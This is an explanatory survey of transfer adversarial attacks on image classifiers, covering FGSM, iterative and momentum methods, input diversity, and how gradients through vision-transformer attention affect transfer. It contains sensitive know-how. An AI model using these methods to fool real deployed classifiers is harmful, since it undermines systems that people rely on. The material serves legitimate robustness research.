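# Vision transformers as source models for transfer attacks: the self-attention gradient, self-ensemble, token refinement and pay-no-attention methods

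## What is a transfer attack, and how does a vision transformer read an image?

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that an image classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The attacker uses a classifier to compute the alteration, by finding whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the classifier's error. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the alteration on one model and then uses the altered image against another model, whose internals the attacker cannot inspect.

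*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported the surprising finding that many adversarial images computed on one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different initial weights, and even networks trained from scratch on a separate set of images. Most of the research that followed used convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up a description of an image from small local filters. Vision transformers (ViTs), introduced in 2020, instead cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another through self-attention. An attacker can compute gradients through either kind of network, but they follow quite different paths.

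### The threat model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort attacks by what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights, gradients and outputs. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and gradients. Some black-box attackers can send the model many images and use the scores or labels it returns, but a transfer attacker sends no trial images. The attacker uses a white-box attack to craft an image on a source model (also called a surrogate or substitute), then applies that image unchanged to the target model, or victim.

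The attacks considered here are mostly untargeted, which means that any wrong class counts as a success. Write x for the clean image, y for its true class, δ for the perturbation and f for the source model. The attacker looks for

maximise J(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where J is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The constraint caps the largest change to any single pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 such values, and the attacker may move all of them, but none by more than ε. The target model appears nowhere in the formula. The attacker maximises the loss of the source and hopes that the loss of the target rises with it.

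The usual budget is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stopped at 16 because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. A 2017 competition on adversarial attacks set budgets from 4 to 16, and most later work on transfer has kept 16. Kurakin and colleagues noted that none of their procedures guarantees a misclassification. They called every output image adversarial, whether or not it fooled a model, and the literature has largely done the same.

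### From one step to many

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The gradient ∇J gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves each pixel value up or down by the full budget.

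Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because neural networks behave linearly enough for many invisible changes to add up to a large one. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, a perturbation of size ε whose signs match the weights changes the output by εmn. This total grows with n even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly and contradicted it. The clean image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions of the network, and the path between them showed more non-linearity than a path in a random direction. FGSM still works, whatever the right explanation is, but if the loss curves along the path, a gradient computed only at the start will soon be inaccurate.

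Recomputing it is the idea of the basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues proposed and which many papers call I-FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)) ), with x₀ = x

Here α is a small step, and Clip moves any out-of-range value to the nearest one that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard test of robustness, uses the same update. In that paper's experiments, PGD starts from random points inside the permitted box rather than from the clean image. The difference is small enough that the library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD with the random start switched off.

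Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM (MI or MIM for short), keeps a running sum g and steps by the sign of that sum:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all the gradients on the same scale, since raw gradients vary a good deal in size between steps. The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. At μ = 0 the method reduces to BIM, and at the usual μ = 1 all past gradients count equally.

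A single pixel shows what the two rules do. Let its original value be 120, so that with a budget of 16 it may end anywhere from 104 to 136. With ten steps, α is 16/10 = 1.6. Suppose the normalised gradient at this pixel, in arbitrary units, takes the values in the second column below. (In a real attack the two runs would meet different gradients once their images had diverged.)

| Step | Gradient | BIM value | Running sum | MI value |
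|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 121.6 | +3 | 121.6 |
| 2 | +2 | 123.2 | +5 | 123.2 |
| 3 | +2 | 124.8 | +7 | 124.8 |
| 4 | −1 | 123.2 | +6 | 126.4 |
| 5 | +2 | 124.8 | +8 | 128.0 |
| 6 | +1 | 126.4 | +9 | 129.6 |
| 7 | −2 | 124.8 | +7 | 131.2 |
| 8 | −1 | 123.2 | +6 | 132.8 |
| 9 | +1 | 124.8 | +7 | 134.4 |
| 10 | +2 | 126.4 | +9 | 136.0 |

BIM raises the pixel seven times and lowers it three times, leaving it 6.4 above its original value. With momentum, the running sum never changes sign, so the pixel rises ten times and finishes 16 above the original, the most its budget allows. Clipping changes nothing in either run, because ten steps of 1.6 cannot exceed 16. Clipping matters when the pixel starts near the end of the scale (a value of 250 can rise only to 255) or when PGD starts somewhere other than the clean image. From a random start at 130, the fourth upward step would reach 136.4,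 and the projection would return it to 136.

### Why iteration can overfit the source model

More steps make an attack stronger on the source model but often weaker on other models. Dong and colleagues crafted images on Inception-v3, a CNN, at a budget of 16. FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of 1,000 images and the related Inception-v4 on 28.2%. Ten steps of BIM fooled Inception-v3 on 100% of the images but Inception-v4 on only 22.8%. BIM's success on the other networks gradually fell as the number of steps increased from one to ten.

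Their explanation compares crafting a perturbation to training a model, with the source model as the training data and the target model as the unseen test data. Perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar images learn similar decision boundaries. But each network also has its own small, irregular regions of high loss. An iterated attack greedily increases the loss and easily ends in one of these regions, at a maximum that the target does not share. FGSM instead "underfits" the source because it takes a long step using a linear estimate that holds poorly over that distance.

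Momentum avoids much of this trade-off. In the same experiment, MI kept its 100% on Inception-v3 and reached 48.8% on Inception-v4. Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive perturbations and found MI's direction steadier, which in their view helps it escape poor maxima. They also suggested that steadier directions produce a larger perturbation overall, and that size alone may help. In the pixel example above, one method used 16 and the other 6.4 under the same budget. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full amount, so some of its advantage over BIM may also come from the size of its perturbation and have little to do with overfitting.

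BIM images sometimes transfer better than FGSM images. In Dong and colleagues' results, BIM images crafted on Inception-v4 fooled Inception-v3 slightly more often than FGSM images did, 35.8% against 32.7%. But the usual pattern, in which FGSM transfers better, still appears in recent work. When Wang and colleagues crafted images on ResNet-50, another CNN, BIM had a lower success rate than FGSM on all seven of the other undefended models they tried, four of them transformers. On the CNN VGG-16, for example, BIM reached 36.5% and FGSM 54.6%.

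If the trouble is overfitting, the obvious remedy is the one that people use in training, namely to vary the data. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, did this to the image being attacked. At each step, with probability p, their method (DI) resizes the current image at random and pads it with zeros at a random offset before computing the gradient:

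xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(T(xₜ; p), y)) )

T is the random transformation, and at p = 0 the method is BIM again. In the main set-up, p was 0.5, and T enlarged a 299-pixel image to some size below 330 pixels and padded it to 330. At a budget of 15, images crafted on Inception-v3 with BIM fooled Inception-v4 14.8% of the time. The rate was 35.5% with DI, 36.6% with MI and 63.9% with both. All four methods fooled Inception-v3 itself on 99.9% of the images. Together, DI and MI add 49.1 percentage points to BIM's rate, somewhat more than the sum of their separate gains (20.7 and 21.8), which suggests that momentum and input diversity do not merely duplicate each other. However, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input transformations can reduce transfer when the source model is itself robust to attack, and that resizing causes most of the reduction.

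*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) uses DIM to mean input diversity with momentum, at p = 0.7. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses DI to mean input diversity on top of BIM. The DIM figures in the first paper and the DI figures in the second therefore describe different attacks.

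### Inside a vision transformer

All these rules need a gradient with respect to the pixels, but nothing so far has depended on how the model produces it. A ViT first cuts a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. A colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a vector called a patch token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. The model then appends a class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information from the patches as the calculation proceeds. The result is a matrix Z with 197 rows, one for each token.

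A stack of identical blocks then transforms Z; the common model ViT-B/16 has twelve. Each block starts with self-attention. Three learned weight matrices produce a query, a key and a value for every token:

Q = ZW_Q, K = ZW_K, V = ZW_V

The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores in each row into positive numbers that sum to one, and these attention weights then mix the values:

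A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Here d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. Without the division by √d, a large d could make the scores so large that one token gets nearly all the weight.

In a simplified example with three tokens instead of 197, the first token's scaled scores might be 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the token's output is 0.67 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third. In the full model, A has 197 rows and 197 columns, so the output for a patch in one corner can include information from the opposite corner in the first block. A CNN needs many layers to connect such distant places. Z enters the output twice, through the weights A and through the values V, so the gradient flows back to the pixels along two paths.

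Each block runs several of these attention calculations side by side, each with its own smaller weight matrices. They are the heads. The block joins their outputs and projects them back to the original width. It then adds the result to the Z that came in, and this addition is a skip connection: it gives both the tokens and the gradients a direct route around the attention. Next comes a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, with a skip connection of its own. Leaving out the normalisation steps, one block computes

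Z ← Z + Attention(Z), then Z ← Z + FeedForward(Z)

After the last block, the classifier head maps only the class token to one score per class. Nearly all these experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss J is computed from the probability of the true class. An ordinary attack on a ViT therefore starts its gradient at the last class token. Naseer and colleagues observed that the class tokens from earlier blocks affect the perturbation only indirectly.

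### The model families

Researchers have altered this design in many ways, and one difference matters a great deal for attacks that use intermediate class tokens. The standard ViT and DeiT carry a class token through every block, while the other models in the table do so only partly or not at all.

| Family | What distinguishes it | Class token |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | The original design, pretrained on a very large image collection | In every block |
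| DeiT | The same layout with a training recipe that needs less data; one version adds a distillation token, through which it learns from a CNN | In every block |
| CaiT | A deeper stack of blocks | Only in the later layers |
| PiT | Pooling between stages, which shrinks the grid of tokens | Few or none, according to Wei and colleagues |
| Visformer | Convolutions in the early stages, attention later | Few or none, according to Wei and colleagues |
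| Swin | Attention inside local windows that shift from block to block | None; the average of the patch tokens can stand in for it |

A letter after the name gives the model's size (T for tiny, S for small, B for base, L for large), and the 16 in ViT-B/16 is the patch width. Naseer and colleagues mainly attacked the versions of DeiT-T, DeiT-S and DeiT-B trained without the CNN teacher, which have 5, 22 and 86 million parameters. Wei and colleagues crafted their images on ViT-B/16, PiT-B, CaiT-S-24 and Visformer-S, two of which have few class tokens or none.

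### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. Wei and colleagues measured it on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They chose only images that every model in the study classified correctly before the attack, so the rate excludes errors the target was already making.

Naseer and colleagues reported a fooling rate, the percentage of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. They used 5,000 images, five per class, and required only that ResNet-50 and ViT-S classify the clean versions correctly. Their other targets may have misclassified some of the clean images, which can make the fooling rate differ from the success rate. Suppose a target classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and the attack turns 40 of those into errors. Of the ten images that were already wrong, four keep their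 label, five change to a different wrong label and one becomes right. The fooling rate is 46%, since 46 labels changed. The success rate over all 100 images is 49%, since 49 are now wrong. On the 90 images that the target originally classified correctly, both rates are 44%.

Papers on defence usually report robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. It equals 100% minus the success rate if both are measured on the same images. Mądry and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on the small photographs of CIFAR10. Its accuracy was 46% under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives the model's total error under attack, which can include images it would have misclassified without an attack.

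## How well do ordinary attacks transfer from and to vision transformers?

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured transfer among three model families: ViTs, ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer models (BiT). A BiT is a CNN trained first on a very large image collection and then on the dataset of interest, as these ViTs are. The study covered eight models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and seven on ImageNet. White-box PGD and MI each reduced the robust accuracy of all seven ImageNet models to 0%, so a ViT's resistance to adversarial images made on other models does not come from general robustness.

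For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and MI on the source and reported the result for whichever attack fooled the target most often. The perturbation budget was about 8 on the CIFAR sets and 16 on ImageNet. Picking the best of three attacks afterwards somewhat overstates how well attacks transfer, because a real attacker cannot see which one worked.

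In the original table of results, the source models run along the top according to the body text, but down the side according to the caption. The paper's own examples fit the caption, since the 5.7% given for CIFAR-10 images crafted on BiT-50x1 and tested on ViT-L-16 is in the BiT-50x1 row. Reading the table as the body text describes it would reverse every asymmetry.

The table below shows the entries averaged by family, excluding pairs in which a model attacks a copy of itself. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 figure first and the ImageNet figure second, both in per cent.

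| Source family | ViT targets | BiT targets | ResNet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 56 / 59 | 52 / 33 | 19 / 37 |
| BiT | 9 / 10 | 64 / 26 | 8 / 18 |
| ResNet | 8 / 24 | 17 / 40 | 85 / 88 |

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that adversarial images generally transfer within a model family and not between families. The ResNets fit this pattern very well, as do the most closely related ViTs. On ImageNet, images crafted on either ViT-B-16 or the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 fool the other about 90% of the time. Transfer also remains high when only the weights differ. On CIFAR-10, images crafted on a separately trained copy of the target fooled it in 86% to 100% of cases.

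The rule has large exceptions. Mahmood and colleagues pointed out that attacks on ImageNet transfer poorly between the two BiT models, succeeding 28.0% of the time from the larger to the smaller and 24.9% in the other direction. Attacks from ResNet-50 succeed far more often against the smaller BiT (55.3%). The larger one, BiT-152x4, seems to be a hard target whatever the source model. Attacks from the six other models, including the smaller BiT, succeed against it between 24.4% and 27.4% of the time.

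Transfer also depends on which model is the source. Adversarial images made on ViT-L-16 fool BiT-50x1 42.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, against 5.7% in the other direction. The rates are 47.6% and 15.5% on CIFAR-100, and 34.3% and 11.8% on ImageNet, where the ViT-L-16 version takes 512-pixel images. The better source varies more between ViTs and ResNets. The ViT is better on CIFAR-10 and for most ImageNet pairs, but the ResNet is better for every pair on CIFAR-100, where ResNet images fool the ViTs 15.3% to 24.5% of the time and ViT images fool the ResNets 7.5% to 14.9% of the time.

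### Does a larger transformer make a better source?

Naseer and colleagues compared the three sizes of DeiT and found that the more accurate models, with their richer features, did not yield perturbations that generalise better. Some of their fooling rates under the plain momentum attack are below, with two CNN sources for comparison. T2T-24 is a transformer that forms its tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring ones.

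| Source | BiT-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | ViT-L | T2T-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (smallest) | 36.22 | 45.56 | 53.26 | 63.84 | 48.44 |
| DeiT-S | 38.32 | 45.06 | 52.66 | 63.38 | 58.86 |
| DeiT-B (largest) | 36.98 | 44.66 | 52.14 | 57.48 | 54.40 |
| VGG-19 (CNN) | 36.18 | 46.98 | 57.32 | 12.80 | 21.84 |
| MNASNet (CNN) | 34.78 | 54.34 | 64.06 | 18.88 | 34.54 |

DeiT-B has about seventeen times as many parameters as DeiT-T but does 0.9 percentage points worse on ResNet-152. That is 45 of the 5,000 images, a difference that a fresh draw of images could easily erase. The 6.4-point drop on ViT-L is less likely to be due to chance. But DeiT-B does better on T2T-24, and with PGD it beats DeiT-T on all four CNN targets. With FGSM, DeiT-T wins on all nine targets. It is safer to conclude that size does not reliably help than that it hurts.

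Mahmood and colleagues found the same on ImageNet. ViT-L-16 has twice as many blocks as ViT-B-16, yet adversarial images made on the two models fool ResNet-50 at nearly the same rate (43.7% and 44.0%), and the rates differ by less than one percentage point on the other three CNN targets. This pattern is not limited to transformers, since the larger BiT, a CNN, was a worse source than the smaller one for both ResNets.

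Naseer and colleagues asked whether large ViTs had no advantage as source models because of their features or because of the attack. If a large ViT has learned features that other models do not share, an attacker can do little except choose another source. If the attack uses those features poorly, a better attack on the same ViT could produce images that transfer much better. Comparing models of different sizes cannot show which explanation is right, since either would leave the large model with no advantage. Naseer and colleagues argued that the attack was at fault, because they obtained higher transfer rates from the same pretrained models by also attacking the intermediate blocks.

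The CNN rows put the ViTs' weakness in proportion. Against BiT-50, all three DeiTs match or beat both CNN sources. Against ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201, they trail the better CNN by roughly 9 to 12 points. Against ViT-L, both CNNs fall far behind. (The momentum results are the ones to use here. For VGG-19, the published FGSM and PGD rows share six of their nine figures to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.)

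### Poor sources or hard targets?

A low transfer rate from model A to model B may mean that A is a poor source or that B is a hard target. To separate the two, we have to fix one model and vary the other. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports enough results to do this. It tests seven iterated attacks with both CNN and transformer sources. Most of these attacks also take gradients at points around the current image. The last attack in the table, AFA, is the paper's own. All rates are percentages, at a budget of 16.

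| Attack | Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 to ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 to ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | 20.4 | 66.6 | 59.7 | 75.6 |
| RAP | 23.7 | 73.5 | 76.7 | 82.9 |
| MuMoDIG | 30.7 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 76.6 |
| NCS | 39.4 | 75.2 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| FGSRA | 44.8 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PGN | 50.7 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| AFA | 56.7 | 84.1 | 87.7 | 88.2 |

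The first two columns show the asymmetry again, with a gap of 27 to 50 points. The last two both have ResNet-101 as the target, and the transformer is the better source under every attack, even though Inception-v3 is a CNN like the target. With VGG-19 or DenseNet-121 as the target, each source is better under some attacks. The first and third columns both have Inception-v3 as the source, and the rate is about 31 to 53 points lower when the target is ViT-B/16 rather than ResNet-101. Most of the asymmetry therefore arises because images crafted on CNNs transfer poorly to the ViT. As a source, the ViT does about as well as a CNN whose architecture differs from the target's.

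This seems to contradict the 2021 matrix, but the rates from ViTs to ResNets there were low compared with transfer between ResNets. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fool ResNet-101 at least 97.9% of the time under all seven attacks. Inception-v3 does not come close to the rates between such similar models either. Zhang and colleagues also did not run plain momentum on their transformer sources. The attacks in the table are stronger, so the results do not show that an ordinary attack would do equally well from a ViT.

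In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, images made with the plain momentum attack (MI) on ResNet-50, a CNN, fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time, MobileNet-v2 53.4% and Inception-v3 37.4%. The rates on transformers were lower, at 28.1% for Swin, 26.2% for Visformer, 22.5% for PiT and 14.5% for the standard ViT. Visformer and Swin build some of a CNN's locality into a transformer, which may be why they were fooled more often than the standard ViT. However, PiT and Swin also differ from ViT in many other ways.

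### What could explain the gap?

Shared pretraining data may contribute something to transfer between models, but it cannot be the main cause. BiT shares the ViTs' large-scale pretraining and the ResNets do not, so if common data made models vulnerable to the same images, BiT should be the better CNN source against ViTs. On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues found the reverse. BiT images fooled the ViTs 7.6% to 13.5% of the time, and ResNet images 18.8% to 26.6%. The CIFAR results fit the idea better, since ViT images fool BiTs there much more often than they fool ResNets. But DeiT, which was trained on ImageNet alone, still fools ViT-L several times as often as VGG-19 does.

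Architecture explains transfer better, though it matters which part of the architecture. Two results are evidence against self-attention, the obvious candidate. The first involves the hybrid model in the CIFAR experiments, which combines self-attention with a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images made with the three pure ViTs fooled this hybrid only 22.6% to 34.9% of the time, less often than they fooled either of the BiT models, which have no attention.

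The second comes from MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, which cut the image into patches as a ViT does but mix them with ordinary feed-forward layers instead of attention. When Zhang and colleagues ran PGN on ViT-B/16, the resulting images fooled MLP-Mixer 94.0% of the time and ResMLP 98.1%. The rates were 63.3% and 66.3% for images made on Inception-v3. This suggests that patches may matter more than attention for transfer, but none of these experiments tested that by changing the patches and keeping the rest of the model the same.

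Attacks can transfer poorly even between models that share an architecture. In the ImageNet matrix, images from the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled the smaller ViT-B-16 90.9% of the time but the 512-pixel version of ViT-L-16 only 64.5%. In the opposite direction, images from the 512-pixel version fooled the 224-pixel version 43.4% of the time, not much more than the 34.3% for BiT-50x1. Changing the input size (and the retraining that goes with it) can evidently reduce transfer more than halving the number of blocks.

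Another explanation is that CNNs trained on ImageNet tend to rely on local texture, such as fur, while ViTs rely more on overall shape. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, connect this difference to spatial frequency. Fine texture consists of rapid changes between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies), and broad shape consists of slow changes (low frequencies). They measured the energy of the loss gradient in each range and found a ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy of 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. On their account, a CNN's gradient fills the perturbation with fine texture that has little effect on a ViT.

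This mismatch could also explain the asymmetry if CNNs depend to some extent on broad structure as well as texture. A low-frequency perturbation from a ViT would then harm both kinds of model, while a textured one from a CNN would harm mainly CNNs. Without that assumption, the mismatch predicts poor transfer in both directions, because it is equally large both ways.

Wang, Gao and Xu built an attack on this idea. At each step, it blurs the gradient to get a low-frequency part and treats the rest as the high-frequency part. It weakens the high-frequency part everywhere except at the 15% of pixels that matter least to the source's loss, which they take to be background. It then removes the component of the accumulated high-frequency perturbation that points along the low-frequency one, and adds the two. With ResNet-50 as the source, this raised MI's success rate on ViT-B/16 from 29.26% to 34.76%.

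The gains are small, and their pattern across targets does not match the explanation. The rate rose by 4.9 points on MobileNet-V2 and 4.4 on VGG-19, both CNNs, compared with 5.5 on ViT-B/16 and only 3.7 on Swin. Input diversity, which does not deliberately target frequency, brought the rate on ViT-B/16 to 53.35%. Adding the method to input diversity changed the average rate over eight targets by between −0.6 and +1.3 points, depending on the CNN source and the budget.

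The translation-invariant method (TI), an older attack, tests the frequency explanation more directly because it smooths the gradient with a fixed kernel, which suppresses high frequencies. If high frequencies were what kept adversarial images made on CNNs from fooling ViTs, TI should help considerably. In the experiments of Wang, Gao and Xu, TI left the success rate on ViT-B/16 at 29.29%, almost the same as with MI, and lowered the rate on Swin from 45.73% to 31.61%. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern, with 15.3% on ViT and a drop from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple frequency explanation, although the test is rough because taking the sign of the smoothed gradient puts some sharp edges back into the perturbation.

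(The two sets of experiments disagree by a factor of two about MI from ResNet-50 to a ViT, 29.26% against 14.5%. Wang, Gao and Xu chose images that the source classified correctly and did not require the same of the target, so their rate can include errors that ViT-B/16 makes on clean images. They also used a slightly larger step. Only comparisons within each set are safe.)

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models attend to different regions of the image, and that CNNs and transformers extract information differently. Both are interpretations of their tables that they do not test. The success of input diversity gives the first idea some indirect support, because input diversity should make a perturbation less dependent on the exact regions that one source uses.

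These explanations also have to account for how much the gap varies with the attack. Using ResNet-50 as the source throughout, Wang and colleagues found that MI's success rate was 43.4 points higher on VGG-16 than on ViT. For MEF, which searches for a region where the loss stays high all around the image, the rates were 95.3% and 68.4%, a difference of 26.9 points. For OPS, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, they were 98.8% and 90.6%. The gap narrowed partly because the rate on VGG-16 had little room left to rise. But the rate on ViT rose from 14.5% with MI to 90.6% with OPS, using the same source model and the same perturbation budget of 16. ResNet-50 evidently shares enough with ViT for attacks to transfer well, so, at least for CNN sources, the poor transfer was due mostly to the attack.

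## What goes wrong with gradients that pass through attention?

An attacker who uses a ViT as the source can also do better by changing the attack, and self-attention is the natural place to start because CNNs lack it. The gradient returns to the pixels partly through a head's values (the value branch) and partly through its attention weights (the attention branch). Researchers have proposed four possible problems with the attention branch. It may depend on attention patterns that only the source model has, or tie patches together in combinations that fail on other models. A few tokens may dominate it. The softmax may also shrink it so much that the attacker misses useful directions. Some of these proposals are based on experiments that changed the suspected cause, and others on correlations or plausible arguments.

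### The two branches

A head computes Z′ = AV, where V = ZW_V. When Z changes by a small amount dZ, the product rule gives

dZ′ = A(dZ)W_V + (dA)V

In the value branch, A(dZ)W_V, the values change while the attention weights stay fixed. In the attention branch, (dA)V, changes in the queries and keys alter the attention weights, and the values stay fixed. Wei and colleagues derived the same decomposition, and their pay-no-attention (PNA) attack sets dA to zero.

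To find dA, take one row of A and call it a, and write s for the scores that went into the softmax. Raising one score sₙ raises its own weight at the rate aₙ(1 − aₙ) and lowers every other weight aₘ at the rate aₘaₙ. As a matrix, the derivative is

∂a/∂s = diag(a) − aaᵀ

where diag(a) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each column sums to zero, since the weights must go on summing to one.

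The token's output o is the weighted average of the value vectors. Multiplying the derivative by the values shows that raising sₙ changes o at the rate aₙ(vₙ − o). The output moves towards vₙ, and it moves faster the more weight token n already has and the farther vₙ is from o.

With two tokens whose weights are p and 1 − p and whose values are v₁ and v₂, the output changes with the first score at a rate of p(1 − p)(v₁ − v₂). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so small changes in the scores hardly affect the output once one token has nearly all the attention. If the two values are equal, changing the scores has no effect, however the attention is divided.

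### A head in which the branches disagree

Suppose every token is a single number, the three weight matrices all equal 1, and the scores are not rescaled. Let z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, and consider the output at token 1. Its query is 1 and the keys are 1 and −1, so the scores are 1 and −1 and the attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119. The output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762.

| Input | Value branch | Attention branch | Full gradient |
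|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | +0.881 | +0.630 | +1.511 |
| z₂ | +0.119 | −0.210 | −0.091 |

For z₂, the gradient through the value branch is token 2's attention weight, 0.119. Raising z₂ also raises token 2's score, which moves the output towards that token's value and contributes 0.119 × (−1 − 0.762) = −0.210. This term is larger in magnitude than the first, so the full gradient is negative.

An attacker who wants to raise this output and uses only the value branch will therefore raise z₂, but raising z₂ from −1 to −0.9 lowers the output from 0.762 to 0.753. The attacks described so far keep only the sign of the final gradient, so a reversal like this affects them more than a change in size. The skip connection does not correct the reversal, because it adds only z₁ to the output at token 1. The class token in the last block of a ViT is in the same situation as token 1 here, since the patches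 can affect it only through attention.

In a real model, each pixel's gradient sums contributions from many entries, heads and blocks, so a reversal at one token doesn't necessarily reverse the sign at any pixel. But the example shows that an attacker who drops the attention branch gives up the full gradient, which is the exact local rate of change of the source's loss. Any approximation is at best equally good for attacking the source, so if dropping the branch improves transfer, the discarded part must have been less useful against the target.

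### When the softmax hides a useful direction

A softmax is saturated when it puts nearly all its weight on one token. Suppose a token gives 99% of its attention to one of two others, so that the two scores differ by about 4.6. Closing that gap would make the scores equal and raise the neglected token's weight from 0.01 to 0.5, but a linear estimate from the gradient at the starting point gives only about 0.055. The gradient therefore greatly understates how much the attention can change.

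In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argued that trained ViTs usually operate in this regime. They studied white-box attacks that can completely repaint one small square of the image, and compared the sizes of the two branches in the first six blocks of several models. On one natural image, the median ratio of the attention branch to the value branch was between 0.027 and 0.066 for five ViT and DeiT models, which they summarised as a factor of about 20. They concluded that ordinary attacks treat the attention weights as nearly constant and work mostly through the values.

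The ratio may understate the attention branch. As printed, the formula multiplies the attention weights by a matrix of ones. Each row of weights sums to one, so the value part always equals one, and the ratio measures the effect of raising every input entry by the same amount. In the two-token head above, that ratio is 0.42, but for z₂ alone the attention branch is 1.8 times as large as the value branch.

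Lovisotto and colleagues also tested their explanation by adding a loss on the scores before the softmax, where saturation cannot shrink the gradient. The loss averages the scores between all the queries and the key of the repainted square, then combines these averages over heads and blocks so that the largest count most. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a 16-by-16-pixel square in the top left corner, 250 steps of ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of ViT-B to 13.5%. Adding the new loss reduced it to 5.0%, and a version that used only the class token's query reduced it to 2.6%. With momentum, accuracy fell to 3.1% under the ordinary attack and 0.1% under both new versions.

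A competing loss from another group, defined on the attention weights after the softmax, left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy even with momentum. This fits the claim that the softmax blocks the gradient. The benefit was much less clear on DeiT-B, where the momentum attack alone left 16.8% accuracy. Adding the class-token version lowered this to 13.1%, but adding the version that used all the queries raised it to 19.3%.

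Lovisotto and colleagues have direct evidence that ordinary gradients miss harmful changes in attention, at least when the attacker knows the model and can repaint a square of the image. They did not test whether such changes transfer to other models. Their method strengthens the attack on attention, while PNA removes attention from the gradient. Both approaches could be sound, because a change that misdirects one model's attention may have no effect on another's.

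### What happens when the attacker drops the branch

Wei and colleagues found that dropping the attention branch has a large effect, which one might not expect if that branch were always about 20 times smaller than the value branch. They divided the twelve attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups (1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12) and either kept or dropped the attention branch in each group, which gives eight paths for the gradient. They then ran ten steps of BIM along each path on 2,000 images at a budget of 16.

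Transfer was worst, at 29.92%, when the gradient kept the attention branch everywhere, and best, at 42.47%, when it kept none. Wei and colleagues reported that success fell as the gradient included more of the attention branches. (Their later comparison of the attack's components gives 26.97% for what appears to be the same baseline, which would make the gain 15.5 points instead of 12.6.)

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), a different group, confirmed the benefit in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* by adding PNA to a stronger attack that uses momentum. With ViT-B/16 as the source, PNA raised success on each of seven other transformers by 10.7 to 14.5 points. The attack fooled ViT-B/16 itself on every image with or without PNA, so the less accurate gradient did not visibly weaken it on the source.

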